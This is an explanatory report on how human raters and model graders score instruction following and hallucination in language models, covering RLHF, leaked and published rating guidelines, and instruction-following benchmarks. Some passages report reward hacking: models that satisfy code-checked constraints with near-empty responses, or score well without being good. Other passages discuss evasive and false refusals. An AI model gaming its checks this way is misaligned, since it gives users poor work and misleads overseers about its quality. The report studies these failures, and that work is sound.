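# How human raters measure instruction-following failures and hallucination in large language models

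## Where human ratings enter the training of a language model

A large language model is a computer program that continues a text prompt by writing a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and the companies that build them pay people to read responses and judge them by written guidelines. The industry calls these people annotators, labelers or contractors, and this report calls them all raters. Raters often assess whether a response did what the prompt asked and whether what it states is true. Companies use some of these ratings in the next round of training and others to produce published figures, such as the share of a model's responses that contain an invented fact.

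### From continuing text to answering questions

Human ratings enter a language model's training during post-training, the stage after pretraining. In pretraining, which uses no raters, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, most of it from the web. The resulting base model has learned a great deal but tends to continue a prompt rather than answer it. Lambert's textbook on the methods described here, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), compares how two models responded to "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base model Llama 3.1 405B gave George W. Bush's name, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar of 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which has had post-training, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

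The classic method of post-training has three stages. In the first, fine-tuning, people write good responses to sample prompts, and the model trains on them by predicting the next token, as in pretraining. It learns the format of a response, such as following a question with an answer rather than more questions.

Good examples are slow to write, and people find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to produce a good one. So the second stage asks for preference comparisons. The model writes several responses to one prompt, and a rater ranks them or picks the better of two. These choices then train a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, a score. Call the scores of two responses *a* and *b*. The reward model's estimate of the chance that a rater prefers the first is

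$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a-b)}}$$

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 points gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores to reduce the average of −log *P* over all the rated pairs, where *P* is the probability the reward model gave to the rater's actual choice. If the first response leads by 2, the penalty is 0.13 if the rater chose it and 2.13 if the rater chose the other one. Training therefore adjusts the scores most for pairs where the reward model gave a high probability to the response the rater rejected. The formula doesn't account for how much better the winner was. Anthropic's early rating forms offered eight grades of preference between two responses, but Lambert notes that training still reduced them to a win or loss.

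The third stage is reinforcement learning. The model generates responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Human raters don't need to read these responses. But the reward model only approximates the raters' judgments, and a model trained too heavily against it produces responses that score well but aren't good. To limit this, developers usually add a penalty that grows as the model drifts from its starting point.

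### Three ways for a response to fail

Instruction following means doing what the prompt asks, including each constraint in it, such as a length, a format or a topic to leave out. Truthfulness means the response is accurate and does not mislead. A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that the response presents as fact. The three often overlap in practice, but not always.

Suppose a library puts up this notice: "The reading room opens at 10. Entry is free on Mondays." A user pastes it into a language model and asks for a one-sentence summary.

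- "The reading room opens at 10. It is free on Mondays." Everything here is true and comes from the notice, but there are two sentences. The response fails on instruction following alone.
- "The reading room opens at 10 and is free on Mondays." This looks perfect. If the notice has a misprint and the room really opens at 9, the response is untrue, although it did as the user asked and invented nothing.
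- "The reading room, built in 1902, opens at 10 and is free on Mondays." Suppose 1902 happens to be right. The response is one sentence long and true throughout, and it still contains a hallucination, because the notice gives no date.

That last error is a closed-domain hallucination, meaning content that is absent from the source text the model was supposed to rely on. A rater can identify it by checking the response against the notice alone. A strict rater might also call it an instruction-following failure, since "summarise" implies staying inside the text, so the guidelines have to specify which label raters should use. An error about the world has no source text to check against, so a rater who sees "Sydney" given as the capital of Australia has to know the answer or look it up.

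A response can also be untruthful without stating anything false. When a question rests on a false premise, a response that calls the matter unclear leaves the user misled. Under the rating guidelines for InstructGPT, the project that set the pattern for this work, the response should rebut the premise.

### InstructGPT

OpenAI made the InstructGPT family of models from its earlier model GPT-3. Researchers had already trained systems on human comparisons for Atari games, simulated robots and text summaries. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied this method to the tasks OpenAI's customers requested, which were mostly open-ended writing but also included question answering, chat, rewriting and many others.

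The researchers hired about 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data company Scale AI. They first screened candidates with a test that compared each candidate's rankings and sensitive-content flags with the researchers' own, with a soft cut-off at 75% agreement. Nineteen of the raters later answered a voluntary survey. About three quarters of the respondents were under 35, and Filipinos and Bangladeshis were the largest national groups.

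The first two stages of training used the raters' work. The fine-tuning set had about 13,000 prompts with written responses, and the comparison set had about 33,000 prompts. For each comparison prompt, a rater ranked between 4 and 9 responses, which is quicker than judging pairs separately because a ranking of 4 yields 6 pairs and a ranking of 9 yields 36. The form encouraged raters to mark responses of similar quality as ties, but the training procedure discarded tied pairs. The last stage used about 31,000 further prompts and no human labels.

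Before ranking the responses, the rater assessed each one alone, giving it an overall score from 1 to 7 and answering a set of yes-or-no flags. Separate flags recorded whether the response failed to follow the correct instruction, whether it satisfied a constraint in the prompt, and whether it hallucinated. Others covered harmful advice, violent content, and whether the response was inappropriate for a customer assistant, among other things. The reward model trained on the rankings, not on these flags, so an invented fact could affect training only by lowering the response's rank.

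The flags were used for measurement, and they produced the best-known numbers. On closed-domain tasks, raters found made-up information in 21% of InstructGPT's responses, compared with 41% of GPT-3's. Each flag was a yes or a no, so a summary with one invented detail counted the same as a summary with six. Only about 12% of the test prompts were closed-domain, so these figures cover a small part of what customers asked for. Ouyang and colleagues checked for errors about the world separately, with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions.

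Both percentages describe models that predate ChatGPT, so they don't indicate how often a 2026 model invents things. The rating form has changed much less. In Scale AI's customer documentation, a rating task still consists of a prompt and several responses. Raters can score each response separately for instruction following and truthfulness, then choose between the responses on a scale and write a justification. They may also rewrite the preferred response, and the rewrite can be used for fine-tuning, so one task can supply data for both of the training stages that use human input.

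### The same rating as training signal and as measurement

Human ratings can be used to train a model, which changes it, or to evaluate it, which changes only what people believe about it. These uses are easy to confuse because the same people often do both kinds of rating on the same screen.

InstructGPT's raters both labelled training data and evaluated the finished models, and the researchers took some care to keep the two jobs separate. They drew the evaluation prompts from customers whose prompts were not used in training. They also hired a second group of raters who had produced no training data, and this group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the first. The guidelines told raters to put helpfulness to the user first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations.

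A mistake in the rater guidelines does more lasting damage in training than in evaluation, where it skews a score but doesn't change the model. Ouyang and colleagues noticed that InstructGPT sometimes hedged on simple questions, offering several possible answers even when one was fairly clearly right. They had told raters to reward humility about uncertain matters, and they suspected that raters had rewarded hedging in general and that the reward model had learned to do the same.

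Comparisons also carry less information about truth than they seem to, because the winning response only has to beat the alternatives on the screen. As Lambert points out, every response in a comparison may be wrong, and the model can still learn something from the choice. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model's responses to those of the same-sized GPT-3 about 85% of the time, but that figure doesn't show how many of the responses were true. Calculating an error rate requires a separate verdict on each response, which the flags supplied.

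Raters cannot always tell whether their work will be used to train a model or to evaluate one. A Chinese-language feature, 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), describes a former marketing writer who found work through Mercor, a company that sells training data to AI developers. On one project, several hundred people wrote sample prompts, ideal responses and detailed lists of what made a response ideal. Managers did not name the customer or the purpose. Ordinary users are in a similar position when ChatGPT prompts them to pick the better of two responses. Depending on the product, a company may train on these choices or only use them to compare models.

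### Who does the rating in 2026

The three-stage recipe has grown a good deal since 2022. Tülu 3, whose developers published the whole procedure, used around a million examples for fine-tuning and a million preference pairs. Companies also repeat the stages. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the method "an ongoing post-training process rather than a one-time algorithm". One reason is that old ratings lose value as the model changes, because comparisons work best on responses from the model being trained or a closely related one. According to Lambert, a typical small contract with a data supplier costs about half a million dollars and provides weekly batches for six weeks, and the buyer is expected to discard much of the early material while the two sides refine the guidelines.

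The workforce has also changed. InstructGPT used 40 contractors, while Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than 4 million dollars a day, or roughly 130 dollars each, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1 as similar firms, and describes a workforce of programmers, legal experts, investment bankers and journalists. Recruiters have advertised 400 dollars an hour for attorneys, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Firms still recruit general raters. The writer in the 凤凰网 feature went on to judge chatbot conversations for instruction following and tone, many of them apparently with people in Malaysia and Vietnam who were practising their English. In November 2026, the science journalist John Horgan received a Mercor recruiting email,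 quoted in *Should an AI Hater Take Cash from an AI Firm?* (2026), seeking "generalists" to write prompts and reference answers and grade model output.

The lawyers and bankers are there partly because the sources of reward have changed. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes two newer sources alongside human feedback. In mathematics and programming, software can often check the answer against a known solution, so no rater is needed. For open-ended tasks, developers increasingly use a rubric, a written list of criteria for one prompt, and have a model grader (a language model doing the rater's job) score each response against it. Professionals can write such criteria for a legal memo or a financial analysis, though models now draft many rubrics. A person who writes a rubric may influence thousands of scores without seeing the responses.

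How far models have replaced people varies by task. According to Lambert, models now write most fine-tuning examples because they do it better than most people can at that scale. It is less clear how much preference data comes from models. In academic experiments, comparisons by models work about as well as comparisons by people, but the leading companies still treat their human data as a competitive advantage, and the mix they use is not public. In evaluation, models do much of the scoring, while people still build the tests and decide what counts as the right answer.

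## Judging whether a response followed its instructions

Companies split the judgement of instruction following into steps so that different raters have a reasonable chance of reaching the same verdict. Raters usually decide whether the prompt is clear and allowed, list its constraints, check the response against each one, grade how serious any failure is, score truthfulness separately, and explain their verdict in writing.

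Companies seldom publish the guidelines they give to raters, and the most detailed public account comes from a leak. Search Engine Land's *Apple’s Preference Ranking Guidelines* summarises a 170-page Apple document for rating digital assistants, dated 27 January 2025, which an anonymous source leaked. Earlier versions from September and November 2024 differed little, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Apple Intelligence Raters Guidelines Leaked* (2025). Ticong (2025) reported in *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* that Scale AI had accidentally exposed training materials for those three clients by leaving them in Google Docs that anyone could open. Most of the remaining public guidelines are templates. Mercor offers sample documents to companies that hire raters, and Amazon and Google publish the instructions they give to model graders. A lab's current guidelines may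 differ from all of these.

### Reading the prompt first

Suppose a user attaches a news article and writes: "Using only the attached article, write three bullet points, each under 20 words, for a twelve-year-old, without naming the company." The article, invented for this example, is three sentences long:

> Corvane Foods will close its biscuit factory in Harlow on 30 June. The factory employs 140 people, and the company has offered 90 of them jobs in Leeds. Its biscuit sales have fallen for two years.

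The rater begins with the prompt alone. Apple's raters first assess whether a request is clear, appropriate or potentially harmful, because this affects what a good response looks like. A refusal would be the right response to a request for help with fraud, but the biscuit prompt is harmless, so refusing it would be a failure. The prompt is also fairly clear. It never says what the bullet points should be about, but the obvious reading is that they should summarise the article.

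Raters also need to be able to skip tasks they can't judge. Lambert (2023), in *Comparison Labeling Instructions*, told raters who didn't know a topic to do some light research or skip the task. LAION, the non-profit behind the Open Assistant chatbot, asked volunteers to research whether a reply was accurate and to skip it if they couldn't tell. The labelling instructions for *Project Omni*, which cover chatbots with assigned personalities, are more restrictive. A rater may reject a task if the character description makes no sense, or if both responses contain personal information such as a phone number. If a response is in the wrong language, the rater has to mark it as bad instead of rejecting the task. Rejecting these tasks would remove some of the worst responses from the data.

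### Listing and checking the constraints

Next, the rater lists everything the prompt requires. It helps to do this before reading any response, because a response that ignores a requirement contains no reminder of it. *Anthropic Claude Opus 4.5*, a page of instructions that Amazon Web Services gives that model when it works as a grader, has a useful list of what to look for, including the information the model should use, the length, the audience, the genre, the style and the type of content.

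Apple's raters also have to identify constraints that are only implied. For example, a question implies that the user wants an answer, and "tell me more about" implies that they want some detail. An implied instruction can also permit something that would normally count as a fault. In the April edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how the company's models should behave, a request to talk like a realistic pirate overrides the usual guideline against swearing, so it would be a mistake to mark the response down for bad language.

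The biscuit prompt contains six stated constraints and at least two implied ones. "Three bullet points" counts as two constraints, because a response could meet one without the other by containing three paragraphs or four bullets. In the three responses that follow, a slash marks each new bullet.

- **Response A:** "A biscuit factory in Harlow will close on 30 June. / The company has offered all 140 workers a job in Leeds. / It has been selling fewer biscuits for two years."
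- **Response B:** "Corvane Foods will close its biscuit factory in Harlow on 30 June. / It has offered 90 of the 140 workers a job in Leeds. / It has been selling fewer biscuits for two years."
- **Response C:** "The owner of a biscuit factory in Harlow will close it on 30 June after two years of falling biscuit sales. / The owner has offered redeployment in Leeds to 90 of the 140 workers. / The other 50 have no such offer."

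| Constraint | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only the article | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bullet points | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Exactly three | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Each under 20 words | Yes | Yes | No: the first has 21 |
| Suits a twelve-year-old | Yes | Yes | Doubtful: "redeployment" |
| Does not name the company | Yes | No | Yes |
| In English (implied) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Covers the article's main news (implied) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

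Response A meets every constraint but gets a fact wrong, since the company offered jobs to 90 people. Response B is accurate but names the company. Response C is accurate but has one bullet that is slightly too long and one difficult word.

Two of the "yes" verdicts in the first row involve some interpretation. The figure 50 in response C doesn't appear in the article, but it follows from 140 minus 90, and most raters would accept it. AWS makes a similar distinction in its measure of faithfulness to the prompt, which concerns information that a reader could not easily infer from what the user supplied. Response A misreads the article but adds nothing from outside it. A company could decide that "using only the article" also requires getting the article right, and A would then fail this constraint too, but either rule can work if every rater applies the same one.

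### Grading how serious a failure is

Many guidelines grade how severe a failure is, because a yes-or-no check would score a response with one bullet two words too long the same as a response that ignores the whole request. Apple uses three grades. A response is "Fully Following" if it meets all the stated and implied instructions, "Partially Following" if it meets most of them but has notable lapses, and "Not Following" if it misses the key instructions, exceeds limits or refuses without reason. Small deviations don't count, and Search Engine Land gives the example of a word count within 5% of the target. If a user asks for 200 words, 190 to 210 is fine and 500 is Not Following, but the rater has to decide where the boundary falls in between.

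A tolerance designed for targets is awkward to apply to limits. Five per cent of 20 is one word, so a rater who measures from the 20 in the biscuit prompt would pass response C's 21-word bullet. A rater who measures from 19, the most words the user allowed in a bullet, would fail it. The simplest solution is to state in the guidelines that a tolerance applies to targets such as "about 20 words" but not to limits such as "under 20 words".

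Mercor's *Writing great instructions* describes several kinds of scale. Raters can use a range of numbers, such as 1 to 4 or 1 to 7, and the designer has to decide whether to include a middle grade or force raters to choose a side. Raters can instead sort work by whether it has major errors, minor errors or no errors, which makes it clearer how a particular mistake affects the grade. They can also tag individual passages with the type and severity of each error, which gives the most detailed feedback but requires better software. The simplest scale is accept or reject, which a company can combine with the others by rejecting any work that contains a major error.

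Mercor's sample rubric for reviewing prompts and responses that raters write themselves has three ratings: major errors, minor errors and "perfect". For completeness, an omission is major if the response fails to address "several major parts of the prompt", and minor if the response covers all the major parts but misses small details. A response that leaves out exactly one major part fits neither description. Gaps like this are common in a first draft, and Mercor recommends keeping a spreadsheet of raters' questions and the answers. It also recommends numbering each version of the guidelines and recording which version applied to each task, so that raters aren't penalised for breaking a rule that didn't exist at the time.

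Naming the company in response B could be a major or minor failure. It seems minor because the user could delete the name in a few seconds. But if the user is preparing a classroom exercise in which pupils guess the company, and copies the bullets without reading them closely, the name gives away the answer. I would not expect two raters to agree on this without guidance.

Guidelines can define severity either by the effort needed to fix the response or by the harm of using it unchanged. The second definition is safer for explicit prohibitions, because a user who forbids something usually has a reason.

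### Scoring truthfulness and explaining the verdict

Raters score truthfulness separately from instruction following so that a response doesn't get credit for accuracy just because it is neat and does what was asked. Apple's scale has three grades, which are "Truthful", "Partially Truthful" (the main answer is right but some supporting details are wrong) and "Not Truthful" (key facts are wrong or the response misinterprets the source). Response A probably belongs in the lowest grade because it contains the claim that nobody will be left without a job offer.

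Apple's definition also rules out closed-domain hallucinations, even when the added information is correct. If a response to the biscuit prompt added that Harlow is in Essex, it would lose marks both for truthfulness and for breaking the instruction to use only the article. A response that breaks an explicit word limit can also lose marks twice, since Apple's raters consider such limits under both concision and following instructions. Adding the scores together would count one fault twice, but this isn't a problem if the company reports them separately.

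After giving the separate scores, Apple's raters grade overall satisfaction on a four-point scale. The rating software blocks the top grade for any response that is not fully truthful, fails to follow instructions, is badly written or is even slightly harmful. None of the three biscuit responses could receive the top grade if the rater had marked their faults.

Finally, the rater writes a justification. A good one for response B might read: "All three bullets match the article and are under 20 words. The first names Corvane Foods, which the prompt forbids." Justifications let a reviewer check a verdict quickly and see whether a rater who passed the response missed the constraint or interpreted it differently. The sample record in Scale AI's *RLHF* has room for two kinds of justification, one for a response's truthfulness score and one for the choice between the responses.

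### Where the guidelines disagree

The same three responses receive quite different grades under different guidelines. Amazon's grader answers "Yes" only if a response satisfies every explicit instruction, and does not consider whether the content is true. Google Cloud's *Metric prompt templates for model-based evaluation* includes an example scale for summaries that combines instruction following, faithfulness to the source and writing quality in one score from 1 to 5. The table shows the most likely grades.

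| Scale | A: false | B: names the company | C: small lapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, following instructions | Fully Following | Partially or Not Following | Fully or Partially Following |
| Apple, truthfulness | Not Truthful | Truthful | Truthful |
| Amazon, following instructions | Yes | No | No |
| Google, summary quality | 1 | 2 or 3 | 3 |

Response A gets the best possible grade on Amazon's instruction-following measure and the worst on Google's summary scale. Both grades follow the scales' rules, since Amazon measures correctness separately and Google gives a 1 to any summary that isn't grounded, meaning supported by the source. But someone who sees only the final number can't tell which kind of failure produced it. A smaller problem with Google's example is that the descriptions of 4 and 5 list the same qualities, so a grader has only the labels "good" and "very good" to separate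 them.

Two further rules in Amazon's instructions are unusual. First, raters answer "Yes" if a response contains everything the user requested, even if it also contains more. Taken literally, this would allow a fourth bullet point about the factory, which Apple's raters would count as exceeding a limit. Second, raters answer "Yes" for a purely evasive response, one without even a partial or related answer. A reply of "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" to the biscuit prompt would therefore be rated as following the instructions.

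The guidelines also rank the criteria differently when raters choose between responses. Mercor's *Example RLHF guidelines* put helpfulness first, then accuracy, then harmlessness, and define helpfulness as following the instructions and helping to solve the task. A rater could therefore reasonably put response A first, though one who thinks a false summary is unhelpful would disagree. Apple tells raters that truthful and safe responses should always outrank misleading or harmful ones, so A would come last. Rankings that put A first would train a model to favor following instructions over accuracy in cases like this, while rankings that put it last would do the opposite.

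### Hard cases

Some prompts contain constraints that no response can satisfy together. If the attached article were a single sentence, "Corvane Foods will close its Harlow factory," a response couldn't give three useful bullet points without adding outside information. It could repeat itself, invent details, write one bullet and explain why, or ask the user for a longer article. Apple's raters consider whether the assistant asks for clarification when a request is ambiguous, and the same approach works here. The rater can give credit to a response that points out the problem, check the remaining constraints as usual, and note in the justification that the prompt was faulty. Marking every response as a failure would be consistent, but it wouldn't show which one handled the problem best.

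Instructions from different people can also conflict. A developer who builds a product on a language model can write a system prompt, a set of instructions that applies to the whole conversation and that users often don't see. If the system prompt requires plain paragraphs and the user asks for bullet points, the response can't follow both. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a chain of command that covers instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI Model Spec, May 2024 edition*, quotes the original rule that "the developer message should take precedence" over a conflicting user instruction. Under this rule, the response should use paragraphs. A rater who can't see the system prompt would mark that response as a failure, so the rating software has to display the prompt. OpenAI's rules are a standard for judging its models, and in the October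 edition of its *Model Spec* (2025), the company acknowledged that its production models did not yet fully reflect the document.

Instructions can carry over from earlier in a conversation. Apple expects raters to read the previous turns, and gives the example of a user who asks for an article for a five-year-old and then writes "Another article please". The second article should also suit a five-year-old. Deciding when an instruction expires is harder. If the user of the biscuit prompt then asks, "Why did sales fall?", the answer should presumably still suit a twelve-year-old and avoid the company's name, because the reader and the purpose haven't changed. The demand for three bullet points applied only to the earlier piece of writing, so a rater shouldn't insist on it. Whether the answer must still use only the attached article is less certain. If it must, the correct response is to say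 that the article doesn't give a reason.

Vague words such as "brief" or "simple" have no exact threshold, and raters can handle them in three reasonable ways. The guidelines can set a number, such as 100 words for a brief answer, which makes raters consistent but will sometimes be wrong for the question. They can require raters to fail only responses that no reasonable reader would call brief. Or raters can leave the matter to the side-by-side comparison, where they only need to decide which response has the better length. Apple's concision scale, which runs from good to acceptable to bad, is close to the second approach, because a long response can still be good if it is relevant and free of distractions. The word "redeployment" in response C poses the same problem, since some twelve-year-olds know it.

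Raters need to judge both whether the model refused and whether it should have. Apple's raters mark an unexplained refusal as Not Following, but they can reward a polite refusal of an unsafe request when they grade satisfaction. *Project Omni* has a separate box for a "false refusal", which is broadly a failure to answer a safe request that the model was not told to avoid. A cookery chatbot told to avoid medical questions would therefore not be at fault for declining one.

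Amazon's rule on evasive responses makes more sense alongside its other measures. AWS's *Anthropic Claude Sonnet 4.0* describes one version of its completeness test, in which the grader decides whether an evasive response was justified. The grader marks the response as incomplete if it wrongly claims that the source doesn't contain enough information, and as complete if the information really is missing. Amazon may have separated the measures to avoid penalising a refusal several times. Quoting the instruction-following score alone can be misleading, because a model that evaded every request would score 100%. It would also get full marks for faithfulness, since an evasive response that contains no information counts as faithful by default.

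When a prompt contains a false premise, following the instruction can require the model to say something untrue. Suppose the user asks, "Using only the article, explain why the company is closing all its factories," but the article mentions only one closure. A response that invents reasons for the others does what the user literally asked, and a grader that ignores truth might pass it. The InstructGPT guidelines favoured correcting the premise. Mercor's sample rubric does too, giving the top accuracy grade only to responses that correct any factual errors in the prompt and treating an uncorrected error as a minor fault. It is fairest to count the correction as compliant, because the user presumably wanted a true explanation. But if the user makes a deliberate assumption, such as "Imagine that the company closed all its factories", the response should accept it. AWS gives its grader a similar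 rule for judging the logic of an argument that starts from untrue assumptions.

### Scoring one response or comparing two

Many rating tasks ask raters to compare responses as well as judge each one, and some ask only for the comparison. Lambert's 2023 instructions had raters use a slider from 1 to 8 to show which of two responses they personally found more helpful. The instructions gave no list of constraints to check, and the slider didn't allow an exact tie, so raters who couldn't choose had to pick 4 or 5 and lean slightly towards one response.

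A comparison can capture differences that separate scores miss. Two responses might both be Fully Following and Truthful, but a rater can still prefer the one that is clearer or better ordered. Comparisons also show how raters weigh one fault against another. The scores for A and B record that one is false and the other names the company, but only a choice between them shows which fault the rater considers worse. Comparisons are also less affected by some raters being stricter than others, because a strict rater is strict with both responses and the effect largely cancels out.

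On the other hand, a preference for C over B doesn't show that both broke the user's instructions, or which ones. Apple's comparison scale runs from "Much Better" to "Same", and "Same" can mean that both responses are equally strong or equally weak. *Project Omni* partly solves this by adding the option "Both A and B are bad" for pairs in which both responses have major problems. Scoring each response separately avoids the problem altogether. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Instruct* (2024) evaluated instruction following this way, rating each response on several dimensions.

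Many companies ask raters both to judge each response separately and to compare responses. In Scale AI's *Instruction Following*, a human evaluation that the company retired in January 2025, raters answered 12 yes-or-no questions about each response and then compared two responses on a seven-point scale. Three raters completed every task independently, two layers of reviewers checked the ratings, and auditors checked a random 10% of the tasks. With both kinds of judgement, a reviewer can look for contradictions, such as when a rater strongly prefers the response with more failures and gives no reason.

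The order in which raters score and compare responses may affect the results. Apple's raters score each response before comparing them, and Google's template has the model grader analyse each response individually before picking a winner. In *Project Omni*, raters choose their preferred response first and score language quality afterwards, although a response with the lowest score on any of several language criteria cannot be the preferred one. A rater who has already chosen a winner may be tempted to find fewer faults in it. Scoring first reduces that risk because the rater has to record faults before deciding which response is better.

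## Turning verdicts into an instruction-following failure rate

The rater who checked the three biscuit summaries gave 24 verdicts, eight for each response. If the rater accepts the word "redeployment", there are two failures, because response B names the company and response C has a bullet that is too long. The failure rate is 8% per constraint (2 of 24 verdicts) and 67% per response (2 of 3 responses broke at least one constraint). Both figures are correct, and a published score could be either.

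### Scoring each constraint or the whole prompt

Constraint-level scoring gives the share of all constraints that the responses met, while prompt-level scoring gives the share of responses that met every constraint in their prompt. Someone who needs a press release with exact legal wording cares about the prompt-level figure, because a release with the wrong wording is unusable even if the rest is good. A developer who wants to know what the model gets wrong learns more from the constraint-level figure. Prompt-level scoring doesn't reflect how many constraints a response broke. If the rater had also failed "redeployment", the constraint-level failure rate would have risen to 13%, but the prompt-level rate would have stayed at 67%.

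The two figures move apart as prompts get longer. If a model meets each constraint 95% of the time, and failures are independent of each other, the chance that it meets all *n* constraints in a prompt is

$$P(\text{all met}) = 0.95^n$$

This gives 77% for five constraints, 60% for ten and 36% for twenty. To get 95% of ten-constraint prompts entirely right, the model would have to meet each constraint 99.5% of the time.

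Real failures are rarely independent. Suppose a model gives 100 responses to a prompt with five constraints and breaks each constraint in 5 of them, for 25 failures in total. Then 95 responses are perfect if all the failures fall in the same 5 responses, and 75 are perfect if each failure falls in a different one. With ten constraints, the range is 50 to 95. Independent failures would leave about 77 perfect responses with five constraints and 60 with ten. Both figures are near the bottom of their ranges, so dependence can raise a prompt-level score much more than it can lower it.

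Failures bunch together when one cause, such as a refusal or a response that stops halfway, breaks several constraints. They spread out across responses when constraints compete. If a prompt requires five facts in 50 words, a response may omit a fact or exceed the limit, but it will seldom do both. An average can also hide one hard constraint. A model that always meets four constraints and meets the fifth 75% of the time has a constraint-level score of 95% and a prompt-level score of 75%.

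Constraint-level scores also need a rule for combining prompts with different numbers of constraints. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) gives a "micro rubric pass rate", which pools the criteria from all the responses, alongside an overall pass rate for whole responses. Pooling gives long rubrics more weight. Suppose one response meets 36 of 40 criteria and another meets 1 of 2. The pooled rate is 88%, the average of the two responses' own rates is 70%, and the prompt-level rate is zero. The labels can also be confusing, because researchers often call the constraint-level score "instruction-level", while *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) uses "ins" for the prompt-level score and "con" for the constraint-level one.

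*Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for post-training, left out criteria that were desirable but not required, because they added noise and pushed the model towards longer responses. It makes sense to leave such criteria out of a failure rate too, since a response that lacks an optional extra hasn't failed.

Prompt-level scoring also magnifies the rater's mistakes. If those mistakes are independent, a rater who wrongly fails 2% of the constraints that a response has met will wrongly fail 18% of the responses that meet all ten constraints in a prompt.

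### Four public tests

The choice of test can matter more than the choice of formula. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AdvancedIF*, scored Meta's Llama 4 Maverick on three tests of instruction following. Its failure rate, 100% minus its score, was 10.1% on IFEval, 48.6% on their own test, AdvancedIF, and 62.6% on MultiChallenge.

IFEval dates from 2023. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues introduced a harder successor, IFBench, in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025). Scale Labs' *MultiChallenge* describes the method of Scale AI's conversation test.

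| Test | Prompts | Who wrote the prompts | Constraints per prompt | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 541 | Researchers, using 25 constraint templates | 1 to 3 | Code |
| IFBench | 300 | Chatbot users, with constraints that researchers added | 1 or 2 | Code |
| AdvancedIF | 1,645 | Hired experts | About 6 to 10 on average, depending on the category | A model with a human-written rubric |
| MultiChallenge | 273 | Models, then human editors | One yes-or-no question | A model with a human-written question |

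### Constraints that code can check

In IFEval and IFBench, each constraint comes with a short Python function that returns true or false. This works for mechanical requirements. For the biscuit prompt, code could count the bullets and words and search for "Corvane", but it couldn't check whether the text suits a twelve-year-old.

IFEval is now mostly of historical interest. Pyatkin and colleagues noted that by 2025 many leading models scored above 80%, including some with only 2 billion parameters. They concluded that most models had overfitted, learning IFEval's 25 kinds of constraint rather than how to follow constraints in general. So they wrote 58 new ones, such as keeping a two-to-one ratio of statements to questions, and attached them to unpublished prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Human annotators checked that each constraint made sense for its prompt.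 GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then leading models, scored below 50% on the new test.

Both tests have a strict and a loose score. Strict scoring runs the check on the response as written. Loose scoring also repeats the check after removing the first or last line and some formatting, so a response doesn't fail just because it opens with "Sure, here is your summary". Two published scores are comparable only if both are strict or both are loose.

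IFBench scores have risen considerably. In May 2026, Ai2 (2026), the institute behind the test, listed Grok 4.20 at 82.9%, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 77.1% and GPT-5.5 at 75.9%. By November, Grok 4.3 led Artificial Analysis's *IFBench Benchmark* with 83.3%, a failure rate of about 17%, while Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 had 82.9%. The ranking doesn't follow general ability. The leading Claude models on Ai2's list scored between 54.3% and 58.6%, although one of them, Claude Opus 4.7, was near the top of Artificial Analysis's overall index. Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis attributes this to companies prioritizing coding and tool use in training, since progress there seldom improves instruction following as well.

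Targeted training can also raise a model's IFBench score without making it better at following other instructions. In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on constraints like those in IFBench. Its IFBench score rose from 27% to 43%, but its AdvancedIF score fell from 39% to 37%. During training, code checked only the constraints, so the model could earn full reward without doing the task. The median length of its responses to a set of test prompts fell from 114 words to 28.5, and eventually to 18. Some responses contained little more than the required words.

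Pyatkin and colleagues had seen a milder version of this. After similar training, one of their models rose from 81.1% to 92.2% on IFEval but fell from 33.5 to 21.3 on AlpacaEval 2, where a model grader compares whole responses. They illustrate the tension with a request for a tiramisu recipe that never uses the same word twice. A response can hardly obey that rule and still be a usable recipe, and a grader that relies only on code rewards obeying the rule.

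### Rubrics written by people

AdvancedIF covers requirements that code can't check. Experts hired through the data company Surge wrote every prompt and then a rubric of up to 20 criteria for it, and other people reviewed the rubrics. The same person wrote both the prompt and its rubric, which reduces the risk that the rubric misstates the prompt's requirements. The test has three parts: single prompts with at least six instructions, conversations in which earlier instructions still apply, and conversations in which the model must follow a system prompt. A model grader, o3-mini, checks each criterion, and a response passes only if it meets all of them.

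Meta's own results date from November 2025, so they leave out the current models. GPT-5 led with an average of 77.9% across the three parts, followed by Gemini 3 Pro with 74.7%. Claude 4 Sonnet scored 63.8%, or 58.2% when it did little reasoning before responding.

He and colleagues also compared prompt-level and constraint-level scoring as training rewards. Llama 4 Maverick averaged 58.1% when rewarded only for meeting the whole rubric and 53.6% when given a fraction of the reward for each criterion it met. They suggest that partial credit encourages a model to meet only part of the rubric, and that it may carry more of the grader's errors into training. On conversations with earlier instructions, however, the fractional reward did better, 64.4% against 56.4%.

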